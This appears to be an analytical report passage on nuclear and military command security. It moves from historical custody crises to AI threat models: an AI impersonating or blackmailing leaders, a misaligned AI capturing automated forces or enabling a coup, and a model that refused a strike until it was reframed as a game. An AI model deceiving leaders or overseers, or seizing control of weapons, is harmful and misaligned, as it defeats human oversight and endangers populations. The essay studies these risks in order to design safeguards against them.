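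Over the next two years the custodians changed sides. Officers of the missile and bomber units in Ukraine swore loyalty to the new state in early 1992, Sokov writes, and the staff of two warhead stores at air bases began to do so in May. Ukraine then possessed some warheads but not the codes to arm them. Russian specialists thought Ukraine could take operational control of the weapons within nine months. A Ukrainian military study advised against trying, mainly because the country couldn't afford to maintain a nuclear arsenal. The missiles were also of little use against Russia because they couldn't hit a target as close as Moscow.

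For a while, therefore, Ukraine held the weapons while Russia held the codes, and both claimed a say over their use. Nobody needed to launch the weapons, so the two governments had time to negotiate, under heavy American pressure. The last warheads left Ukraine for Russia in 1996.

### Incirlik and Voronezh-45

The attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016 put American nuclear weapons at risk. The United States is thought to keep about 50 nuclear bombs in underground vaults at Incirlik, a Turkish air base. Tanker aircraft from Incirlik refuelled the plotters' fighters, and Turkish police later arrested the base's commander. The government cut off outside electricity to the base for about a week, so the Americans relied on generators. American troops guarded the vaults throughout. Hostile Turkish forces could have besieged the base and perhaps eventually taken the bombs, but they would still have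 had to get past the coded locks to use them.

In June 2023 the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary company, mutinied and sent columns north towards Moscow. Kyrylo Budanov, Ukraine's military intelligence chief, later said that some fighters had turned off to Voronezh-45, a nuclear storage site, to seize small Soviet-era devices. He said only the closed doors of the store had stopped them. But his agency's *Wagnerites Had Intention to Capture Nuclear Weapon and Reached 'Voronezh-45' Nuclear Base* (Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, 2023) acknowledges that surveillance tracked the fighters only to a point about 100 kilometres from the site.

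Budanov offered no evidence, and Reuters could not establish whether the fighters reached the base, according to *Wagner fighters neared Russian nuclear base during revolt*. A source close to the Kremlin told Reuters that the fighters had entered an area "of special interest", Ukrainian News reported. But a resident of Talovaya, the column's last known location, said it stayed there until it turned back, according to The Moscow Times (2023). The White House saw no sign that any weapons were at risk, and Russia had said about 20 years earlier that it had eliminated all its portable nuclear devices. Ukraine was at war with Russia and had reason to make the Russian arsenal look insecure, so Budanov's claim is weak.

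Even if it is true, the fighters would have needed to do much more than get inside to use a weapon. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists told Reuters that they would have found the weapons only partly assembled, according to International Business Times' *Wagner Came Close To Stealing Backpack-Sized Nuclear Bombs From Russian Base*. He doubted that they could have detonated one.

### Informal checks on American presidents

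Custodians may also worry about a leader whose authority nobody disputes. In August 1974, when Richard Nixon was about to resign over the Watergate scandal, his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on any unusual order from the White House. No written instruction seems to have been found.

In *Peril* (2021), Bob Woodward and Robert Costa report that General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, did something similar on 8 January 2021, two days after Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol. He reminded officers in the Pentagon's command centre that any launch procedure had to include him, and made each one confirm it. Milley later told Congress that he was part of the chain of communication, not the chain of command, and had only gone over existing procedures.

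Schlesinger, as defence secretary, had a better legal claim than Milley, an adviser, to see an order before commanders acted on it, but neither could veto a lawful one. Milley broke no rules if he was only asking officers to follow them, but if he expected them to hold back a valid order until he agreed, he was claiming a power that Congress had never given him. Under the 25th Amendment, the vice-president and a majority of the cabinet can transfer an unfit president's powers, but that would take hours at best, too long to stop a launch.

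An informal check can stop an impostor as well as a reckless president. But if one general can secretly add a step, a worse general can too, and the public can't know whether the step will still be there next time.

### How much do the cases prove?

| Crisis | Possession | Technical ability | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algiers, 1961 | At risk | Little risk | Disputed at the base |
| China, 1966 to 1969 | At risk | Unclear | Factions all claimed Mao's support |
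| Soviet coup, 1991 | Stayed with the armed forces | Sources disagree | At risk |
| Ukraine, 1991 to 1996 | Partly passed to Ukraine | Russia kept the codes | Disputed |
| Incirlik, 2016 | Some risk | Little risk | Not at risk |
| Wagner, 2023 | At risk only if Budanov is right | Little risk | Not at risk |
| Washington, 1974 and 2021 | Not at risk | Not at risk | Officials limited it informally |

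Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of these crises, and the custodians often waited, refused or asked for confirmation. That is some reason for optimism, but six foreign crises are a small sample. If each had carried a 1 in 10 chance of nuclear use, there would still have been about a 53 percent chance (0.9^6) that all six ended without it.

No one in these cases set out to use a weapon, either. Challe wanted something to bargain with, or perhaps a symbol of power. Sokov thinks the Soviet plotters raised the alert to warn the West not to interfere. A custodian can wait fairly easily when nobody is insisting on a launch. A plotter determined to use a weapon would have pushed much harder, and we don't know how Thiry or the crews at Khabarovsk would have responded.

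Pauly and Sagan suggest asking, for any near miss, whether good design or luck prevented disaster. Both played a part. Designers had put codes on the warheads in Ukraine, but nobody had planned for Thiry's choice or for events in Azerbaijan in January 1990. An airman told Sokov that a crowd there had blocked a runway to stop Soviet bombers from taking nuclear weapons to safety, and that one crew fired the aircraft's cannon into the concrete to scare people away.

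Pauly and Sagan write that Yeltsin responded to the 1991 coup by taking the president's bodyguards and communications away from the KGB's successors, so that one agency could no longer isolate him so easily. But Tsypkin knew of no changes to the launch system.

### If an AI spoke for the leader

De Gaulle thought his commanders would recognise an order from him by his distinctive voice, but that would not protect against an AI that imitated it. Launch orders now also require codes, but in a crisis custodians make many smaller decisions without them, such as whether to load an aircraft, let a convoy through the gate or hand over a briefcase. They base these decisions on whatever evidence they have of who is in charge.

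In 1991 those signs were often false, and some officers noticed. The KGB's communications people blamed a rock slide for the broken link to Gorbachev. Colonel Boldyrev, who ran the unit responsible for the briefcase, had heard about the new Emergency Committee on the radio and didn't believe the explanation. The off-duty officers in Crimea heard a broadcast saying that Gorbachev was too ill to govern, but they knew he was well because he was due to fly to Moscow that day. Gorbachev had refused to resign, so the plotters had no statement from him to support their story. An AI could have faked one with his face and voice, and could have answered Boldyrev's calls to his officers.

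Custodians would probably catch an impersonation if they had time to check and a method the AI couldn't control. The surest way is to send someone they trust to see the leader in person. This would take hours, but the delay would do little harm in a coup with no missiles in the air.

If an AI blackmailed a leader into giving an order, visiting the leader to check it would not help, because the leader would confirm it. Few leaders would start a nuclear war to keep a secret, so blackmail would probably work better for smaller orders. A leader might agree to dismiss a cautious general, move some warheads or give a new official access to the command system. Each of these orders would be lawful, and the custodians would have no clear reason to refuse.

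An AI might be able to influence a leader without threats. When Yeltsin had a heart attack in 1995, his security chief, Alexander Korzhakov, reportedly took the nuclear briefcase and said, "Whoever has the button has the power." Korzhakov was powerful because he controlled access to a weak president. An AI that wrote a leader's briefings, screened the calls and recommended appointments could have similar influence without taking the briefcase. The leader might sincerely agree with everything it suggested. Custodians would see the real president giving the orders, and no law requires a president to have good advisers. Schlesinger and Milley acted because the president's behaviour worried them, but an AI could make its leader seem calmer and better prepared than before.

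Custodians who learn to distrust what they see and hear are harder to fool, but an AI could exploit their distrust too. If it flooded a country with convincing videos of two rival presidents, each calling the other a fake, the custodians might sensibly refuse to obey either. The AI would not control the weapons, but the country would be unable to use them, even in response to a real attack, until the doubt was resolved.

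## Would an automated force be easier to capture?

If militaries replaced enough of their people with autonomous weapons, an intruder might be able to take over a large force without having to fool or persuade many people. An autonomous weapon carries out any correctly coded order it receives, but a person may hesitate or become suspicious. In 1961 General Thiry hesitated for a day over whether to set off the device, and in 1991 Colonel Boldyrev did not believe the story about the rock slide.

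Torges (2026) sets out this argument in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

### How control gathers in fewer places

Torges first describes how an army turns one order into many. If a commander orders the army to take and hold an island, officers at each level break that order into smaller ones, until someone steers a ship to particular coordinates and someone else fires at a particular target. The commander controls the force only because people at every level pass the orders on faithfully.

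But soldiers have some independence. They can question an order that doesn't fit what they see, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is clearly illegal. During the Algiers coup, many French conscripts stopped cooperating after they heard de Gaulle on their transistor radios forbidding them to obey the rebel generals, and the coup collapsed within days.

Replacing these soldiers with machines that always obey would remove this protection. Torges gives the example of the "loyal wingman", in which one pilot directs several drones that do the work of human wingmen. The next step is a lead drone that receives an order such as "suppress the air defenses in that sector" and works out every movement and attack for the rest of the swarm. The pilot then directs only the lead drone. Militaries could repeat this at higher levels until one person commanded a fully automated force.

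Torges calls each person or machine that passes on orders a node, and argues that the danger depends on how few nodes control a decisive share of the force. A handful of nodes is much easier to compromise than a thousand. In the extreme case, one successful attack on the top node captures everything below it. Today's forces are far from this extreme, since most of their weapons still need crews.

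Torges names three kinds of attacker who could exploit such a force. Outsiders, such as a foreign state, could hack an important node in its network. Insiders could use their authority over the machines to stage a coup. A misaligned system, meaning an AI whose aims differ from those its owners intended, could misuse its place in the network. A hostile AI might be the outsider or the misaligned system, or it might help the insider.

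The argument holds even if each node is harder to break into than before. A well-encrypted control system may be more secure than a tired lieutenant taking orders by telephone, but an attacker who breaks into it might gain control of thousands of drones, compared with one platoon for fooling the lieutenant.

### Ten commands and a shared flaw

Suppose a country divides its forces into ten equal commands, and an attacker needs six of them to overpower the rest. Each command has a 1 in 10 chance of being compromised. If those chances are independent, the chance that the attacker gets at least six is about 1 in 6,800. If all ten commands run the same AI model, and the attacker can compromise them only through a flaw in that model, either all ten are compromised or none are. The chance that the attacker gets at least six is then 1 in 10, about 680 times as high.

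The table also shows the results when the commands are divided equally among two or five models, each with an independent 10 percent chance of a usable flaw.

| Models in use | Chance of losing at least one command | At least two | At least six |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 19% | 19% | 1% |
| Five | 41% | 41% | 0.9% |
| Ten | 65% | 26% | 0.015% |

Using more models makes an attacker more likely to capture part of the force but less likely to capture nearly all of it. If two commands were enough to seize the country, ten separate models would look worse than one. Even then, different attackers might compromise the two commands in different years, whereas a shared flaw could give one attacker every command on the same day.

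The 10 percent figure is invented, and the example assumes that a flaw always gives the attacker full control. In practice, the same flaw might let an attacker fire weapons in one command and only read documents in another, because the model has different permissions in each.

Real forces fall somewhere between full independence and a single shared flaw. Commands with different models may still use the same cloud service, login system or chips. Even a small shared risk makes losing many commands at once much more likely. If one-tenth of each command's 10 percent risk came from a flaw common to all ten, the chance of losing six would be about 1 percent, nearly 70 times the chance if the commands were fully independent. The risks are also linked because an attacker skilled enough to break into one command is more likely to succeed against the others.

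The war with Iran provided an example of dependence on one model. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) notes that Central Command used Claude through a single platform, Maven. A hidden fault in Claude could have affected targeting across the theatre. It would not have spread to the drones because, as Steckler points out, the AI in today's drones is mostly software built for one task rather than a frontier model like Claude.

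Sharing a model can also make people worse at catching mistakes. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) warns of "algorithmic monoculture", in which commanders lose the variety of thinking that lets some of them notice what a shared model misses. Two headquarters that check each other's plans with the same model may both approve the same bad plan.

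### Ordinary procurement

Khursheed and Turner argue that ordinary military procurement lowers the level of ability an AI would need to take over. An AI that wanted to overpower today's armed forces would have to build its own weapons or win over a great many people. If governments, for normal military reasons, buy autonomous weapons and connect them to AI command systems, they will have done most of this work already. A less capable AI might then succeed, because it would only need to subvert a system that already controlled the weapons.

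Automation seems to make a force easier to capture, but how much easier depends on what the military buys. A drone that soldiers must unpack, arm and launch makes capture only slightly easier, while one that waits in a sealed launcher and takes orders from a distant AI makes it much easier. A purchase can also make capture harder if it replaces old software full of default passwords with something more secure.

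### AI-enabled coups

A person could exploit an automated force in much the same way. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) distinguish an AI takeover, in which a superhuman AI seizes power for itself, from an AI-enabled coup, in which it seizes power for the small group that controls it. They consider the coup about as serious as the takeover but much more neglected.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) sets out the argument in full. Anyone planning a coup today has to persuade soldiers to take part. Military coups are rare in established democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. With enough autonomous weapons, a coup leader would not need soldiers.

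One route to capturing an automated force is a badly designed chain of command. In one scenario, a government rushing to match a rival buys robot soldiers whose makers have trained them to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody has settled which comes first, so the robots obey some illegal orders. Other routes are robots that are secretly loyal to their developer and a simultaneous hack of many weapons. The hack would be easier if one company's AI had designed most of the weapons and reused the same software in them. A group could also secretly build its own robot army, but that would not involve capturing existing forces.

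In another scenario, which needs no autonomous weapons, most officers rely on the same AI adviser and a few plotters hack it. The plotters then use it to tell every officer at once that the coup has the army's support and has already succeeded. Coups often succeed because they look inevitable, so officers who would have resisted may stand aside. This could work even if the weapons themselves were entirely secure, because the shared flaw would be in what officers believe.

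All this assumes AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when Davidson and colleagues were writing, though AI has advanced a great deal since then. The robot scenarios also assume machines that can fully replace soldiers, but armies have not replaced their soldiers.

### Three safeguards from nuclear practice

Nuclear weapons already put overwhelming force under the control of a few people, so Torges looks to them for safeguards and groups these under integrity of command, containment and soundness of command.

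Integrity of command means that the force acts only on genuine orders. In nuclear forces, a code in the launch order authenticates it. For a drone swarm, a person could digitally sign an order that specifies an area, a period and a type of target, and each drone could reject any instruction outside those limits, even one from its own lead drone. This would stop an outsider without the signing key, and would restrict a misaligned lead drone as long as the drones checked the limits with separate, simpler software. However, the drones would also ignore a sensible new instruction if jamming kept the signature from reaching them, so they might let a column of tanks pass because it was a mile outside the permitted area.

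Containment limits how much of the force one compromised node can reach. For example, a forged order that fooled only one missile squadron's crews could not launch the other squadrons' missiles. A military could also let each control system command at most 100 drones, and use models from different developers in neighbouring units. It would then have more software to test and repair, and some units would have worse models. It would also find it harder to coordinate an attack by 1,000 drones, and it may have bought the drones for attacks of that size.

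Forethought also proposes a remote off-switch that is hard-coded and doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. The switch would help against a misaligned system, but an enemy who stole its code could disable the force, so each group of weapons would need its own switch.

Soundness of command requires checks on the orders themselves. A military could require two officers from separate chains of command to approve any large attack, or any use of autonomous weapons inside the country. Forethought suggests that bigger changes of strategy should need more approvals, and that a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. But every extra approval takes time, which matters most when missiles are on their way. An enemy could also paralyse the force by killing or cutting off one of the approvers.

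Torges expects commanders to accept integrity and containment fairly readily, since both protect their control from outsiders and faulty machines. But soundness of command restricts the commander, who usually has to agree to it before it takes effect. Even commanders who are not planning a coup may object. Many sincerely believe that a second opinion will lead to deaths, and a head of state may see the restriction as a limit on powers that voters granted.

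The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how strongly a military can resist outside limits. The comparison is imperfect, because a general might accept limits from a court or a second officer that the Pentagon would not accept from a private supplier.

Nuclear practice is also a weaker guide to soundness than to the other two safeguards. The United States has had nuclear weapons for more than 80 years without formally requiring a second person to approve the president's order to use them, so it may not readily add such a requirement for drones.

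### Do people refuse when it matters?

Torges's argument relies heavily on human independence, and the historical record on that is mixed. Forethought cites more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, all of which relied on people. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, who compiled the figures, counted 457 attempts, so about half failed. Soldiers have also committed atrocities on orders. At My Lai in 1968, American troops killed several hundred Vietnamese civilians. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and some of the villagers and saved a few of them, but most of the soldiers there did not refuse their orders.

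Keating (2026) argues in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people advised by a machine can believe its mistake until the last moment, as the false report about the Chinese ship shows. Supporters of human control tend to picture Stanislav Petrov, who doubted a machine's false warning.

Officers who can disobey orders can also start a coup, as the French generals in Algiers did when they rebelled against an elected government. Machines that obeyed only orders with de Gaulle's signature would have ignored the generals. Automation could therefore protect a government from its own generals, but it could also make it much easier for the head of that government, or an AI that had captured the signing system, to seize total power.

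Refusal helps even if most soldiers obey, because a large operation gives many people a chance to object. If 500 soldiers each had an independent 1 percent chance of refusing or warning someone, the chance that at least one would do so would be more than 99 percent. Real soldiers copy one another, so the true figure is lower, and one objector may not stop the operation. But a plotter can't be sure that nobody will talk, which probably deters some coups.

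### Could machines refuse unlawful orders?

Developers could train military AI to refuse unlawful orders, as Forethought recommends. Such an AI would not fear its officers or want revenge for a dead friend, so it might refuse orders that soldiers would obey.

The difficulty is deciding what the law requires. In a constitutional crisis, two people may both claim to be president, each with lawyers who support the claim. An automated weapon may also lack the information needed to tell whether an order is legal, since the same order could be legal in one situation and murder in another. Forethought considers letting a committee settle such questions, but points out that the committee could stage a coup if the machines always deferred to it.

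Identical machines would also tend to make identical decisions. An insider could test thousands of wordings on one copy until it accepted an illegal order, then send that wording to all the others. This is a realistic worry, because language models have refused to take part in a nuclear strike when asked directly, then done so when it was presented as a game. Training different models to judge orders separately would help, as it does against other shared flaws.

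An enemy could also exploit refusals by convincing the machines that a lawful defence was illegal, which would disable them without a break-in. Commanders will therefore want narrow rules. Forethought tentatively suggests forbidding autonomous weapons to fire on the country's own citizens and leaving any domestic uprising to human soldiers. This rule is easier to apply than the whole law, though an attacker might get round it by giving a weapon false location data.

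American policy puts more emphasis on obedience. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026), the president told the Pentagon in a June memorandum to update its rules so that AI respects the chain of command. Those rules could still let AI refuse illegal orders, since a commander has no authority to give them, but a contractor might reasonably conclude that the Pentagon wants weapons that do as they are told.

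### Forces that keep their people

Militaries may also keep enough people for a long time. In a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Steckler (2026) expects trust in AI to determine how widely the American military uses it. Old equipment also tends to stay in service. The Air Force recommended replacing the A-10 attack aircraft in 1986 and was still flying it more than 35 years later.

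But even a mostly human army might not prevent a coup. Forethought notes that some coups have succeeded with a few battalions, when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. So if a country automated only the units that guard its capital, its leaders and its main communications, someone who captured them might be able to seize the government even if 95 percent of the armed forces were still human.

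Those people would then have to decide whether to fight. After an ordinary coup, many officers accept the new rulers because they are fellow citizens and seem to have won. An AI that openly seized a few hundred drones would probably unite the rest of the army against it. It would have a much better chance if its orders appeared to come from the president or a respected general, because other units might then stay in their barracks.

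## Will pressure for speed erode human control?

Many writers expect the pressure of war to make commanders keep fewer people in automated forces. Paul Scharre, who studies military AI at the Washington think tank CNAS, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that militaries don't necessarily want to remove people, but competition may leave them little choice. He warns of a "battlefield singularity", when combat becomes too fast and complex for people to follow, and of "flash wars" that escalate as suddenly as a stock-market crash. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its rivals' machines made bad decisions but made them faster.

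The argument is that faster weapons leave commanders less time to decide, so one side will hand some decisions to machines and its rivals will copy it to avoid losing. People would still approve each action, but so quickly that approval would become a formality. Automation would then spread from conventional warfare into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), because the two share sensors and communication links.

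### Do faster weapons and rivals force automation?

Missile defence best fits the argument that pressure for speed erodes human control, because ships' guns like the Phalanx have an automatic mode so that they can react quickly enough to incoming missiles. But in more than 40 years, that automation has hardly spread to the rest of the ship. Destroyers that carry the Phalanx still need a human order to fire a cruise missile at a target on land.

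In Ukraine, drone makers have automated the last part of an attack mainly to beat jamming, not to save time. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026) cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. One Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for $300, so the incentive to automate is strong.

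Yet Russia also countered jamming by connecting drones to their pilots with long fibre-optic cables, and Ukraine raced to copy the method. The cable keeps the pilot in control, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. Competition forces armies to copy each other's successful methods, and some of those methods keep people involved.

Nuclear rivals have been slower to imitate each other. The United States has known about Perimeter for decades and has not built its own version. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests one reason is that the more confident a country is that it could retaliate after a first strike, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with nuclear AI. American leaders can rely on submarines to retaliate, but a country with a few missiles in known places would feel much more pressure.

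A government might also automate for reasons other than speed. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An enemy may doubt that a leader would start a nuclear war, but has less reason to doubt that a machine would if the leader can't stop it.

### When approval becomes a formality

The best figures on speed are for targeting. An official at the US agency that analyses satellite images said that object-recognition software had raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000. According to Steckler, adding Claude to Maven raised that number to 5,000 a day.

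Twenty people each working an eight-hour shift would have less than two minutes for each of 5,000 targets. Giving every target ten minutes would take more than 100 reviewers. But the official was probably describing what the system could do at its fastest. Over the first 38 days of the war with Iran, American forces struck about 340 targets a day. At that rate, the same 20 people would have 28 minutes per target.

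Few militaries publish how long they take to approve a target. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted an intelligence officer who reported spending about 20 seconds on each person that a program called Lavender had marked as a militant in Gaza. Officers told the magazine that they mainly checked that the target was a man. If these accounts are accurate, approval had become a formality, but Israel's military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts examined each target independently.

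American pilots, by contrast, described waiting longer for permission to fire even as technology improved. They waited about five minutes in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s, where the rules were stricter. Commanders can therefore choose to be slow, at least against an enemy who can do little to exploit the delay. Hegseth has complained of "overbearing rules of engagement", so his Pentagon may choose differently. Critics at a Washington hearing warned that targeting may now move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

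Human control can also weaken without pressure for speed. Annett and Giordano describe five levels of autonomy and see a problem as early as the second, where an AI only ranks options, because the ranking influences what commanders think before they begin to deliberate. By the third level, people may just watch the machine act. Annett and Giordano argue that the danger comes less from autonomy itself than from people who stop engaging with what the machine does. This is a model rather than a measurement, but it fits the experiments on over-trust in AI.

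### Sensors and links that serve both kinds of war

The American satellites that would detect a nuclear attack also watch for conventional missiles. In January 2020 they helped warn American troops in Iraq of an Iranian missile attack. Some military communications satellites carry messages for both nuclear and conventional forces. If the Pentagon installs AI to interpret data from such satellites faster in a regional war, officers watching for a nuclear attack may receive the AI's interpretation too.

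Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, has announced plans for a tool of this kind. The software would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence on space and missile threats, and is supposed to find connections that human analysts miss. If nuclear warning officers came to rely on it, AI would become part of NC3 without anyone having proposed to automate a nuclear decision.

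Systems shared by conventional and nuclear forces also make it harder to keep a conventional war from becoming nuclear. An attack on a shared satellite might look like preparation for a nuclear strike. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that autonomous weapons could attack sites connected with nuclear weapons and provoke nuclear retaliation.

An AI's mistaken reading of a radar track can easily pass through these links from a conventional network into a nuclear warning, but an order to launch cannot, because it still needs the codes and the crews.

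### AI in American nuclear command

American commanders want AI in NC3 mainly because it is fast. *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (Trevithick, 2025) quotes Major General Ty Neuman, who plans for the Air Force's nuclear command, as saying that without AI "we're going to lose". Neuman wants AI to choose the fastest and most secure route for a message from the president to the forces. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using AI to predict when equipment will need maintenance and to spot trends in cyberattacks. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, wanted to give a president options in a couple of minutes instead of hours.

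All these officers except Rose also promised that a person would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and Rose called for oversight and thorough testing. Neuman said people must stay in the loop to make sure the data is right, because AI is only as good as its data. That may be hard to do at the speed he wants. He also said that a human operator could not tell which of many communication routes an enemy had compromised, so the operator would have to trust the AI's choice of route. An AI that deliberately chose a bad route could delay or lose a genuine order.

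Scharre and Depp judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026) that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some work on nuclear AI continues, including on protecting nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) from cyberattack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) records the view of more than 60 specialists, who met in Washington in February 2026, that AI was already in parts of NC3. The two accounts are compatible, because low-priority work can still go ahead.

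The specialists listed eight possible uses, ranging from weapons research and maintenance to early warning, planning and advice to the president. They thought research was among the less risky uses and decision support potentially among the most dangerous. Choosing among them is becoming urgent because the United States is spending about $79 billion on modernising NC3. Futurism reported that Jon Wolfsthal, then director of global risk at the federation, told Politico that the Pentagon seemed to have no standing guidance on whether or how to put AI into NC3.

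### Russia and China

Russia's renewed Perimeter may have an automatic mode, but that doesn't mean it uses modern AI. China's conventional forces are "not waiting for AI breakthroughs" and are adopting many small improvements, according to Georgetown University research cited in Hvylya's *China's Defense AI Experiments Move Faster Than the Pentagon Can Procure*. There seems to be no public evidence that either country has given AI a role in deciding whether to use nuclear weapons.

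China's leaders may face growing pressure to decide quickly whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's 2025 report on China's military says that Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and that a warning can reach a command centre within three or four minutes. China traditionally planned to absorb an attack before retaliating, so its leaders had little use for warnings this fast. If they now plan to launch before enemy warheads land, they will have as little time to decide as an American president and less experience of false alarms.

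### What governments have promised

The table shows how much the main commitments differ.

| Commitment | What people must control | Force |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, August 2022 | Actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Political pledge |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Joint political statement |
| Section 1638, US defence act for fiscal 2025 | The execution of the president's decision | US law, but it only states a policy |
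| US report to the Nonproliferation Treaty conference, May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Political pledge |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | Military decisions involving AI, especially "major military actions" | One US official's account |

Biden and Xi made their statement in Lima, after China had reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks for months. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* notes that the two countries had never agreed on this before. Scharre and Depp call the statement a valuable first step.

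Congress has been cautious about turning such pledges into binding law. In April 2023 Senator Edward Markey and three members of the House introduced a bill that would essentially have made the Pentagon's human-in-the-loop policy law, according to *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won’t Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons*. Congress passed the weaker section 1638 instead.

The Arms Control Association has collected looser statements from other nuclear states. Russia says that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. China wrote in November 2025 that people must take "ultimate responsibility" for weapons. India says nuclear decisions will remain under human control, and Pakistan supports the principle and urges all nuclear states to endorse it.

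The United Nations has had less success with the countries that matter most. In December 2024 the General Assembly passed a nonbinding resolution on military AI by a large majority, over Russia's opposition. Russia later accepted human control as an important limit, but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law doesn't define them. In late 2025 the Assembly passed another nonbinding resolution, which urged nuclear states to publish policies that keep AI in nuclear command under human control. More than 100 countries voted for it, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

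The newest commitment is also the vaguest. On 20 November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. Neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). No one has defined "major" either, so the agreement might allow a drone that picks its own targets in a skirmish but not a swarm of 1,000.

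### Warning and advice

A president could rely on AI for everything except the final "decision to use nuclear weapons" and still keep the 2024 promise. For example, one AI might classify radar signals as missiles, another might summarise the enemy's intentions, and a third might rank the possible responses. NTI argues that it is unclear what meaningful human control would be in such a case, particularly if AI had left leaders so little time that they had to rely on it.

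The American, British and French paper goes further than the 2024 statement because it covers "informing" decisions, which should include warning and advice. But it requires only human "control and involvement", and an officer who just reads an AI's assessment to the president would count as involved. The American wording has also changed. In 2022 the Pentagon promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. The 2026 report promises a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing those decisions, and a single person somewhere in the process might be enough to meet that promise. The change may just be loose drafting, but no agreed definition rules out this weaker reading.

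The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) observes that attempts to govern nuclear AI have focused on keeping a human in the loop. If an AI deceived a president into ordering a strike, a human would still be in the loop, so the AI could start a nuclear war without anyone breaking the promise made in 2024.

### Reasons to expect slow change

Steckler's Carnegie study sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and human oversight. Many of its examples have little to do with AI, such as the US Army's new fitness test, which it began developing in 2013 and settled on in 2025. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator to deliver several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years, but it had delivered only hundreds of drones by the deadline.

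Commanders also hesitate to trust software with their crews' lives. In 2024, during fighting with Yemen's Houthi militants, the captain of an American warship delayed installing an AI update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) treats building troops' trust in AI as a separate problem from buying the technology.

Automation would take decisions away from senior officers, which gives them another reason to resist it. Steckler finds it hard to foresee military leaders losing their authority to approve the use of force any time soon. Several former heads of Strategic Command were "very adamant" about keeping a human in the loop, according to a Lawfare interview.

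This evidence is strongest for autonomous drones, the study's main example, and weaker for software. It is also mostly about peacetime, while the people who fear a race for speed have in mind a total war with an equal opponent. Steckler expects such a war to remove most of the obstacles, though factories and training would still take time.

### Orders and money

In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth calls for an "AI-first" force and says AI will redefine military affairs within a decade. Hvylya reports that he has also told the Pentagon to take a "wartime approach to blockers" that slow AI adoption.

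American defence funding reached about $1 trillion in 2026, and Trump has asked for $1.5 trillion for 2027. But most of the money still goes to people and conventional equipment. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, a little over 1 percent of that year's total.

Simple products can be delivered quickly even on modest budgets. A small company won a $30 million contract for the LUCAS attack drone in the summer of 2025, and American forces were flying it in combat less than a year later. Software can spread even faster. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil 54 days after ordering it, according to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026), and within about six months more than 42 percent of the total defence population were using it.

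Pressure for speed will therefore probably weaken human control over intelligence, planning and warning well before it removes people from decisions to fire most weapons. Militaries can install new software quickly in these three areas, and the promises about nuclear launch barely apply to them.

### What a fail-safe review would check

NTI wants every nuclear state to carry out fail-safe reviews, which are periodic, independent checks of whether nuclear systems are safe from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Such reviews have worked before. The Pentagon commissioned one in 1990 that recommended coded control devices for American submarines, which had received them by 1997. Congress ordered another review in the defence act for fiscal 2022.

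A review that covered AI would first identify where it is used, including in the conventional systems that supply nuclear warning. Reviewers could then check whether one model interprets data from both satellites and radars, who can change that model, and whether officers could still read the raw data if they switched the model off. They could also feed the model forged data in an exercise and see whether anyone noticed.

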